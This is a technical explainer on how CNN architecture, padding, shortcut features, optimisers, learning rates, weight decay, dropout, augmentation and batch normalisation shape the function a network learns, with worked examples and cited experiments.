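Even in ConvNeXt-L, a random one-pixel shift changed which picture was most similar about 14% of the time. Much of this instability doesn't show in the predicted label, but it matters to anyone who reuses the representation for another task. The alias-free convnet (AFC) is exactly stable when pixels that leave the image on one side return on the other. A real camera movement brings new pixels into view, so this guarantee no longer applies.

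Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, still call strict, guaranteed shift invariance an open challenge. With their subsampling method, shifts changed none of the predicted labels on CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images, but their proof covers only shifts that wrap around. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, also attribute sensitivity to shifts to the fully connected layers of VGG-16, which have a separate weight for every position. Replacing these layers with an average over the grid and one small layer cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. A periodic sensitivity remained, except when the shift was a multiple of the pooling step.

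Transformers have the same weakness. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that a small vision transformer gave an image the same label after 83.7% of wrap-around shifts. A redesigned version did so after 99.2%, and the two models had almost identical accuracy.

### Padding and absolute position

Padding at the borders can make a CNN's units respond to where something is in an image as well as what it is, even though a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. A 3 by 3 kernel shrinks the grid, so most CNNs surround the grid with zeros before each convolution. If the image consists entirely of ones and the kernel of nine ones, the output is 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. The output therefore marks the border even though the image is uniform, and later layers can carry this signal further inwards.

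Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether trained networks contain information about position. They froze a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained one small convolutional layer to turn its activations into a horizontal ramp from dark to bright. The ramp was the same for every photograph, so producing it required information about each pixel's position but not about the photograph's content. The layer's output had a correlation of 0.742 with the correct ramp when it used activations from VGG-16, 0.933 when it used ResNet-152, and 0.012 when it used the photograph directly. The correlation for VGG-16 was just as high on entirely black images, so the signal did not come from typical scene layouts, such as sky at the top.

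Without padding, VGG-16's correlation fell to 0.381, but this comparison is flawed because the researchers removed the zeros from a network trained with them. A second test avoids this problem by applying the small layer directly to the photograph. Adding a ring of zeros around the layer's input raised its correlation from 0.012 to 0.274, and a second ring raised it to 0.397. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues conclude that CNNs without padding do not encode position, and that position information helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

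### Skip connections and parallel branches

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. With three such layers F₁, F₂ and F₃, the result is

h₃ = x + F₁(x) + F₂(h₁) + F₃(h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the sums after the first and second layers. If each F is a 3 by 3 convolution with a ReLU, the four terms have receptive fields 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. In a plain stack, the third layer has only the 7-pixel field. A channel deep in a network with skip connections can therefore carry a fine detail from an early layer alongside a feature that covers a wide area. Parallel branches have a similar effect. Inception networks apply kernels of several sizes to the same input and put the results side by side as channels of one layer, so units at the same depth have different receptive fields. In both designs, the depth of a unit says less about the size of the feature it detects, which matters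 to anyone who tries to read the units.

It is hard to measure how much difference skip connections make, because networks that have them usually differ from plain ones in other ways too. Brendel and Bethge used an algorithm that scrambles a photograph but approximately preserves its local features, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm fails with ResNets and DenseNets, which both have skip connections, and according to Brendel and Bethge the reasons are not fully understood. These networks are also deeper than VGG-16, so the skip connections may not be the cause. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) points out that a skip connection with a stride is another source of aliasing, because it discards values without blurring them first.

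### When an easy feature displaces a better one

Several features of an image often predict the same label, and the learned function may not depend on the most reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained five-layer fully connected networks on rows of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each row contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other half contained a hard feature, which requires a nonlinear combination of the inputs. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature agreed 90% of the time.

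The loss partly explains why a network that has learned an easy feature may fail to learn a hard one. For two categories, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct category's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that category. At the start p is about 0.5 and the slope is −0.5. Once the easy feature has raised p to 0.95, the slope is −0.05, so the signal for adjusting the weights that could extract the hard feature is only a tenth as strong. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the same process in images, where learning coarse patterns early leaves too little signal for learning fine ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the slope stays large for examples on which the easy feature is wrong. A network with enough parameters may memorise those examples instead of learning the hard feature.

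The architecture helps to determine which features are easy for a network to extract. Hermann and Lampinen generated images of coloured, textured shapes and tested AlexNet and ResNet-50. Even before training, a linear classifier could read colour most accurately from the upper layers, then shape, then texture. Training preserved this order. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was much easier to read from the trained network, and when shape and texture did, shape was easier to read. In some AlexNet layers, shape even became harder to read than it had been before training, although it predicted every label perfectly.

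In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how often a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They made one feature more available by giving it larger numbers in the input. Linear models were relatively unaffected, but a single hidden layer with ReLU was enough to make networks depend too much on the available feature, and more layers made this worse. For very wide two-layer networks, and with some approximations, they also proved that this bias towards available features is absent without a nonlinearity and present with ReLU. Those networks were fully connected, but ResNet-18, a CNN, behaved similarly when trained on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. It relied too much on the larger object, even when the smaller one's colour predicted the label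 more reliably. This may help explain why classifiers often use the background of a photograph.

Changing a network's architecture can change which features it uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang et al., 2025) replaced ReLU with activation functions learned in an outer training loop. On data with shortcuts, different activation functions led networks to use different image features. On ordinary image classification, the best functions performed about as well as ReLU, and those that started from ReLU stayed close to it. That part of the study used small fully connected networks, so it is only indirect evidence about CNNs.

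The architecture can also compute functions it does not favour. Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Both halves predicted the label perfectly, but the networks depended entirely on the digit, even with more parameters or stronger regularisation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment and finds networks that do use the photograph. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grew.

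An easy feature can also mislead people who study the activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that even after networks had learned several features, some took up much more of the representation than others, depending partly on their complexity and the order in which they were learned. A feature may therefore matter to the output but be hard to notice in the activations.

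### Choices made for speed and size

Designers usually choose strides to save computation and padding to keep the grid from shrinking, but changing either has several effects at once. Without its five pooling steps, VGG-16 would have a final grid of 224 by 224 positions instead of 7 by 7, which is 1,024 times as many. Aliasing from pooling would disappear, but the receptive field of the last convolutional layer would shrink from 196 pixels to 27, smaller than that of the largest BagNet. The extra computation is also an obstacle. BagNet, which subsamples less than ResNet-50, processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50. To limit computation, Zhang left the first strided convolution of several networks without a blur.

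Removing the padding from VGG-16 would shrink its final grid to a single position and reduce the first fully connected layer from 102.8 million parameters to about 2.1 million. Any change in the learned function could therefore come from the missing zeros, the smaller grid or the smaller layer. Islam and colleagues ran this test only on VGG-16 because, in a ResNet without padding, the two grids that a skip connection adds together would no longer have the same size.

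The size of a side effect also depends on training. In the one-pixel test by Azulay and Weiss, the ResNet-50 from PyTorch changed its label for 6.1% of the crops, while the ResNet-50 from Keras, another library, did so for 14%. The two versions have nearly the same design, and a user could not have predicted from its description which figure to expect.

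## How the learning algorithm picks one function among many that fit

Even with a fixed architecture, many functions usually fit the training data, and the learning algorithm determines which of them a training run produces. A model with two weights is enough to show this. It predicts

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and its training set is a single input, x = (1, 2), with target 5. All weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly.

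With the loss ½(f(x) − 5)², where f(x) = w₁ + 2w₂, the slope is f(x) − 5 for the first weight and twice that for the second, so gradient descent always moves the second weight twice as far as the first. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2). Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves both weights equally far and ends at (5/3, 5/3). A third solution, (0, 2.5), has the smallest sum of absolute weights.

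| Rule | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 1.67 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | (0, 2.5) | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 5 | 3 |

All four solutions also give the same output for (2, 4), which is a multiple of the training input. Their outputs for (1, 0) differ because the training point does not determine the individual weights.

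Gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point, although the loss contains no term that rewards closeness. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, also introduces implicit bias with a linear least-squares model.

Sign descent is a simple stand-in for Adam, one of the most common optimisers. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's slope and another of the squared slope, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, only the sign of the slope remains (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*). Full Adam would also end at about (5/3, 5/3) here, because the second weight's slope is always twice the first weight's, and the division removes that factor of two.

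### From two weights to a deep network

In a deep network, too, the data and the loss only partly determine the function, and the update rule and the starting point determine the rest. But "closest to the start" is not a general rule for deep networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a lazy regime from a rich one. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and the two-weight example is a fair guide. In the rich regime, the features change. A small change to the set-up can determine which regime applies. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a much smaller one. With an output multiplier of 30, its weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, they grew and turned towards the features of the smaller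 network. Zhao warns that a theorem about the lazy regime may not explain how networks learn features, which is what most people want to know about a CNN.

The example also understates the effect of the learning rate η. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the model's error by 1 − 5η. At η = 0.1 the error halves, at 0.2 it vanishes in one step, and above 0.4 it grows. Whenever training converges, it ends at the same weights, so the learning rate affects only the speed. This happens because a linear model's loss has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of a deep network's loss varies with the parameters, so the learning rate also limits where training can settle.

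### The stability limit

Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, the loss is about ½ad², where d is the distance from the bottom. The slope is ad, so one step of gradient descent gives

d ← d − ηad = (1 − ηa)d.

If a exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a valley whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. In the steep direction, the factor is −0.8 at η = 0.09, so the error shrinks, but −1.2 at η = 0.11, so the error grows by a fifth with every step. The limit therefore applies to the largest curvature in any direction, which Cohen and colleagues call the sharpness and which equals the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

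They trained networks using the whole training set at every step. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. Once it reached that limit, it stayed there or slightly above, and the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new limit, which shows that the learning rate had been limiting it. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009, which would make training impractically slow.

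A limit on sharpness does not necessarily change the learned function. Suppose f(x) = abx has weights a and b, and the only training example is the input 1 with target 1. All weights with ab = 1 fit, and the sharpness there is a² + b². It is 2 at a = b = 1, and about 16 at a = 4 and b = ¼. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so gradient descent can settle at the first point but not at the second, although both define the same function, f(x) = x. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharpness affects accuracy on new images, and wrote that they did not know whether sharp solutions differ from others in any important way.

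Later work partly explains the edge. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the value 2/η from the relation between consecutive steps. Simon and colleagues describe how oscillations at the edge push the parameters towards flatter regions, which counteracts the rise in sharpness. Several optimisers that use the full training set closely follow the path of gradient descent with tiny steps and an added penalty on curvature. Why sharpness rises is still an open question for realistic networks.

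Most people train on small batches of images. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the quantity that settles at 2/η in this case is the "batch sharpness", the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The sharpness over the full training set is generally lower, though the difference can be slight. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a full-set sharpness of about 200 with batches of 100 images, against 208 for training on the full set, and almost no gap with batches of 2,000. The batch sharpness in that experiment was about 183, below the full-set value, so the pattern Andreyev and Beneventano describe is not exact.

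Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. With β = 0.9, steps in a constant direction build up to ten times their original size. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, corrected for this build-up and compared ten optimisers, most of them momentum variants, on CIFAR-10. The choice among these optimisers made little difference over a wide range of low and medium learning rates, where their loss and sharpness curves almost coincided. The curves separated only near the edge of stability, where each optimiser has its own limit. Lee and Lee did not test Adam or other methods that scale each parameter's step separately.

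### Learning rates and image features

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, tested whether the learning rate changes which image features a CNN relies on. They trained many ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each at a different fixed learning rate, and then trained each network further at small rates. They split every test image into four components: its constant background colour, coarse patterns, medium patterns and very fine patterns. They then measured accuracy on images that contained only one component.

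Networks that started at a small learning rate relied about equally on all four features, with a slight preference for background colour and coarse patterns. Starting rates just above the highest rate at which training converges led to much heavier reliance on medium patterns and the best test accuracy after the second stage. Even higher starting rates had neither effect. The preference for medium patterns persisted after the second stage, so it did not depend on the final learning rate. These networks were trained with the overall size of their weights fixed, to control the learning rate precisely. An ordinary ResNet-18, trained with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, gave similar results and reached about 95% accuracy.

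Networks trained with too high an initial learning rate did worse when the rate dropped straight to a small value, but largely recovered when it was lowered gradually through the best range. Two schedules with the same first and last values can therefore produce different networks.

In another experiment, a large learning rate made a network use more features. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2023) trained a CNN on generated data with strong and weak signals. The network learned the weak signal at a rate of 1.2 and reached 99.38% test accuracy. At 0.1 it didn't learn the weak signal and reached 93.75%. But when Sadrtdinov and colleagues generated inputs with 16 equally useful features, moderately large rates made networks concentrate on a few of them. The difference is probably due to the data. Each of Sadrtdinov's inputs contained all 16 features,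 so a network could use only a few and still classify the inputs correctly. In the 2023 experiment, a network that doesn't learn the weak signal misclassifies some of the inputs that depend on it.

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019) proves, for a simplified setting, that with a small learning rate, learning one pattern can keep a network from learning another well, much as an easy feature can interfere with a hard one. Once the network has learned the first pattern, the loss has too little slope on the examples that contain both for the network to learn the second from them. It then has to learn the second pattern from the few examples that contain only that pattern, and it overfits them.

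Some apparent effects of the learning rate only reflect how far training has progressed. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared runs at equal training loss instead of after an equal number of passes. In their synthetic tasks, this removed most of the effect of the learning rate, but not the effect of Adam's separate scaling for each parameter. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 categories, stronger scaling lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones. The researchers measured losses and the sizes of updates, not image features, so their findings do not contradict the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, but they do weaken any comparison that stops all networks after the same number of passes.

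### Batch size and stopping time

The gradient of a batch is an average over randomly chosen images, and using four times as many images halves its random error. Batch size and learning rate therefore jointly determine how noisy training is. Simon and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for mini-batch gradient descent (SGD): doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, with half as many steps, leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. With 50,000 images, for example, batches of 100 at η = 0.1 take 500 steps per pass, and batches of 200 at η = 0.2 take 250. For Adam and similar optimisers, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. Someone who doubles the batch size to use a larger graphics card, but leaves the learning rate alone, also makes training less noisy, which generally leads to a sharper solution.

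When training stops affects which function the network learns, not just how accurate it is, because training reduces some errors faster than others. In the valley with curvatures 20 and 1, ten steps at η = 0.04 reduce the error in the steep direction to a ten-millionth of its initial size but leave 66% of the error in the shallow direction. Networks without nonlinearities learn the components of a task largely one after another, starting with the strongest. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

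### Do optimisers differ only in speed?

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that, although large networks train well, different optimisers take different paths to different minima, and solutions with a similar loss can differ in other ways. Some functions that an architecture can represent may also be out of reach for a given optimiser. Researchers have mostly judged optimisers by how fast they lower the loss, a habit that Pascanu and colleagues trace to the field's history. Early critics feared that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima. Later experiments and theory suggested that almost all minima in large networks are about equally good, which left speed as the main thing to improve.

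Their own evidence comes from small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the slopes of others. All three started from identical weights, with settings tuned for each. In the first test, a network learned three versions of the digits in turn, each with its pixels in a different fixed order. With Shampoo, the network forgot less of the earlier versions, and its activations varied in fewer independent directions. In the second test, a network learned 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it retained some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help, so the difference was probably not just due to speed.

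Pascanu and colleagues also describe how to deliberately build a preference into an optimiser. Multiplying each weight's step by the weight's own size makes small weights hard to move, so many of them stay near zero. In the two-weight example, this rule starts from (0.0001, 0.0001), takes very small steps, and ends at about (0.016, 2.49), close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. They concede that rewriting the model's parameters could have the same effect, and they call their examples closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

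Ruan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a CNN of ordinary size, on ImageNet with SGD, Adam and Muon. Muon is a newer optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and gives every independent direction of the gradient equal strength. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and used the same number of passes through the data. On photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions, the network trained with Muon had the highest average accuracy, although SGD was slightly better on blur and digital distortions. SGD beat Adam on ResNet-18, but Adam beat SGD on a vision transformer, so the effect of an optimiser depends on the architecture. Because the comparison fixed the training budget but not the accuracy on clean images, some of Muon's advantage may come from faster training.

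Muon also appears more likely than SGD to favour a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that revealed the digit. On test images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the network trained with Muon was influenced more by the pixel and less by the digit's shape than the one trained with SGD.

It is also hard to say in general which internal properties are desirable. Ruan and colleagues found that the transformer's activations varied in more independent directions when it was trained with Muon than with Adam, and linked this to better performance on new tasks. Pascanu and colleagues, however, linked variation in fewer directions to less forgetting.

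### A test on financial data

In image classification, one optimiser often gives a more accurate network than another, which makes it hard to tell whether the networks' functions differ in ways unrelated to accuracy. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) used a task on which most models do about equally well, predicting how much a stock's price will fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, trained each of the twelve combinations 13 times, and compared predictions on 564,795 observations. The table gives the average distance between the predictions of two networks.

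| Architecture | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | One Adam and one Muon run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 |
| CNN | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 |

The ratio divides the distance between runs of different optimisers by the average distance between repeated runs of the same optimiser. For the CNN, the distance between Adam and Muon runs was 38% larger than that average, and 22% larger than the distance between repeated runs of the less consistent optimiser. The fully connected network's ratio is high partly because its Muon runs were so consistent.

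Cortesi and colleagues then gave the optimisers identical initial weights and data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, networks from different optimisers disagreed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as networks from repeated runs of one optimiser. The exception was the transformer with Adam and Muon, where the two levels of disagreement were the same. The result was also unclear for the LSTM with Adam and SGD in the experiment without matched starts, where networks from the two optimisers disagreed no more than repeated runs of the less consistent one.

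In the matched runs, the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of the typical forecast error, but the predictions differed by 5 to 17% of it. Such differences can matter in practice. Trading strategies based on two fully connected networks had almost the same return for their risk, before costs, but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings per day and the other 10.5%.

Cortesi and colleagues also found signs of the stability limit. When they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten for a fully connected network trained with SGD, its sharpness rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling. The higher learning rate had been keeping the network from a solution that fit better. Networks trained with Adam and Muon behaved differently.

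The study is good evidence that changing the optimiser can change the learned function without changing the accuracy, but the size of the effect may be different for images. Stock prices are noisy, so networks with similar accuracy can learn very different functions. A simple linear formula even had a lower average error than any of the neural networks.

### What a theory of training could predict

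The learned function depends on many choices, but some aspects of training are highly regular. Simon and colleagues argue from these regularities that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they compare this theory to mechanics in physics. Within a family of architectures, the final test loss falls along a predictable curve as the computation, the data and the network grow. The largest curvature of the loss, called the sharpness, settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If people scale the initial weights and learning rates correctly with a network's width, they can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it for a wide one.

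Another regularity, neural collapse, appears in the last hidden layer of a classifier. Late in training, the activations for images of one category cluster around their average, and the averages of the different categories spread out as evenly as possible. In a network with ten categories, the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, should approach 96°. Two networks could both have this geometry even if one recognises a tench by the fish itself and the other by the fingers holding it.

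Simon and colleagues expect a theory that mainly describes totals and averages over many weights and images, and they write that it will be too low-level to explain meaning on its own. For that they look to research on individual features and circuits. Their list of open problems includes how the pressure towards low curvature affects the features a network learns, and how to define "feature" formally. They also favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over strict bounds on the worst case. An engineer could therefore use a successful theory to choose a learning rate and roughly predict the test loss, but not to explain why a particular network labelled one scan malignant, or to determine whether a small change to the scan would reverse the label.

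## How regularisation works and why settings cannot be judged one at a time

Regularisation deliberately favours some functions over others, which an optimiser and its learning rate do only as a side effect. It includes any change to training that aims to improve accuracy on new images, even if accuracy on the training images falls. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation are the usual methods for CNNs. Batch normalisation was introduced to speed up training, but it often has a similar effect. Each method has a simple textbook explanation, but how well that explanation holds depends on the other training settings.

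### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the term (λ/2) · ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. The slope of this term for each weight is λw, so a step of gradient descent becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η · ∂L/∂w.

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, weight decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth of a percent at each step. A weight that the training images never affect halves in about 69,000 steps, so only weights that the data consistently reinforces stay large. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) gives the usual explanation that discouraging large weights leads to smoother models. In the two-weight example, adding a little weight decay makes training end close to (1, 2) wherever it starts.

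Networks with weights of different sizes can often compute the same function, but this account treats weight size as a property of the function. In a ReLU network, the weights in one layer can be made smaller and those in the next larger without changing any output. With batch normalisation, the next layer does not need to change. The account also fails to explain why weight decay sometimes improves accuracy on the training images, as Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recall in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*. A penalty that only kept the network from fitting too closely should not have that effect.

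### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets every activation in a layer to zero with probability p and divides the surviving ones by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. At p = 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes either 0 or 6. After training, the network uses all its units. For a unit that computes the weighted sum Σ w_i a_i, dropout adds random variation with variance

p/(1 − p) · Σ w_i² a_i².

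Suppose two units both have activation 1 and their weighted sum should be 2. With dropout at p = 0.5, the variance of the sum is 4 for the weights (2, 0) and 2 for the weights (1, 1). Under a squared-error loss, this variance adds to the average loss, so training tends to spread the weight over both units.

The calculation covers one linear layer. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring positions carry similar information, so deleting single values removes little of the information passed to the next layer. Dropout may also add little if the network already has other regularisation. *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that batch normalisation can reduce the reliance on dropout in some settings. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with many settings. Their standard network, with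 batch normalisation and strong augmentation, reached 76.2% accuracy. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 gave 76.9%, a gain small enough to be chance in a single run. Accuracy then fell to 75.0% at a rate of 0.5 and 72.5% at 0.9.

### Augmentation and the choice between texture and shape

Data augmentation randomly changes each image every time the network trains on it, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, and keeps the label. The loss is then lowest if the network labels all these versions correctly. Of the four methods, this is the most direct way to train for a property of the learned function, such as giving a dog the same label whether it faces left or right. But the loss covers only the training images and the chosen changes. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, random crops made networks stable mainly on photographs that resembled the training set.

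Augmentation that is harmless in one task can also remove information that another task needs. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) tested different settings for training CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, on microscope images of tissue. Of the augmentation settings, one crop ratio gave both the highest accuracy on colon tissue (91.1%) and the lowest on lung tissue (56.3%).

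Augmentation can also change which features a network relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people picked one of the two categories, they picked the one matching the shape about 96% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so only 22% of the time. They then trained the same architecture on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. That network picked the category matching the shape 81% of the time.

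Ordinary augmentation also affects whether a network relies on texture or shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that aggressive random cropping makes networks rely more on texture, presumably because a small crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves its surface visible. With milder crops and added colour distortion, noise and blur, their networks classified by shape in most cases. So a designer who adds random crops to make a network less sensitive to position may also make it more dependent on texture.

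The convolutional architecture therefore does not fix the preference for texture. This preference is also an incomplete measure of the learned function, because a conflict image shows which cue the network favours but not how much it uses the other one. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained by different methods and found that shape preference and similar measures could not reliably predict how well a network handles new kinds of images.

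### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each channel using the current batch of images. If z is the channel's value before the ReLU, the layer computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the batch and all positions, and γ and β are trainable. Suppose z takes the values 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the fraction gives −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If we double the channel's weights, z becomes 4, 8, 8 and 12, the mean and standard deviation double too, and the fraction gives the same four numbers as before.

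During training, the output for one image depends on which other images are in its batch. This adds noise, somewhat as dropout does. After training, μ and σ are fixed.

Researchers disagree about why batch normalisation works so well. Its inventors, Ioffe and Szegedy, wanted to keep the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting during training. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) recount in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* that later researchers rejected this explanation and credited a smoother loss or the higher learning rates that the method permits. Wan and colleagues still called the mechanism a mystery. Researchers do not dispute the effect of doubling the weights, which can be derived exactly with algebra and completely changes what weight decay does.

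### Why learning rate and weight decay act as one setting

Let w be the weights of one channel that feeds into batch normalisation, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Multiplying w by any positive number leaves the loss unchanged, so g is perpendicular to w, because moving along w changes only its length. Doubling w also halves g, because a small step of a given size turns w half as far when w is twice as long.

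A toy loss from Li, Lyu and Arora shows both:

L(x, y) = x² / (x² + y²).

At (1, 1) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), at a right angle to (1, 1). At (2, 2) the loss is still 0.5, but the gradient is (0.25, −0.25).

We can therefore write the gradient's length as G/‖w‖, where G is its length when w has length 1. A step adds a perpendicular piece to the slightly shrunken w, so by Pythagoras

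‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)² ‖w‖² + η²G² / ‖w‖².

Gradient steps always lengthen w and weight decay always shortens it. The lengthening is strongest when w is short, and the shortening is strongest when w is long, so the length settles where the two balance. For small ηλ, the shrinkage per step is about 2ηλ‖w‖², and the balance is

2ηλ ‖w‖² = η²G² / ‖w‖², which gives ‖w‖² = G · √(η / 2λ).

Only the direction of w affects the function. One step turns w by an angle of about

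η‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = ηG / ‖w‖² = √(2ηλ).

The gradient size G cancels, so the angle by which each step turns the weights depends only on the product of learning rate and weight decay. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the angle is 0.0045 radians, or about a quarter of a degree. It is the same at η = 0.2 and λ = 0.00005. With the second pair of settings, the weights settle at 1.41 times the length they reach with the first, but this does not change the output.

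Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that weight decay cannot simplify a normalised function and instead changes the effective learning rate. (The paper prints √(η/λ) for this rate at balance, but its own formulas give √(ηλ).) Wan and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, the length and the angle converge to their balanced values. They also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001, and the measured angle agreed well with the formula in the convolutional layer they plotted. With momentum α, the angle is √(2ηλ/(1 + α)), so a momentum of 0.9 reduces it by about 27%.

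Weight decay thus makes the steps larger, although people usually expect regularisation to restrain training. Without it, the weights keep growing and each step changes their direction less. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate without weight decay fell by a factor of ten within 50 passes through the data. *Norm matters* (2018) trained networks without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to reproduce the step sizes of a run that had it, and accuracy was similar throughout training. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) even claims that weight decay does not regularise normalised networks at all. That seems too strong, since larger steps are noisier and noise can itself regularise, but the effect is indirect.

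Weight decay can even destabilise training. Li, Lyu and Arora trained a small ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there. Once the loss was near zero, the gradient was too small to lengthen the weight vector. Weight decay kept shortening it until a step changed its direction so much that the loss jumped.

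### Where the derivation stops holding

The derivation assumes that batch normalisation cancels the scale of every weight, but this is not true of the output layer, where weight decay remains an ordinary penalty. Biases are also an exception because their step size depends on η but not on λ, as *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) notes. Doubling η and halving λ therefore makes the biases move twice as fast, while the weights turn at the same rate.

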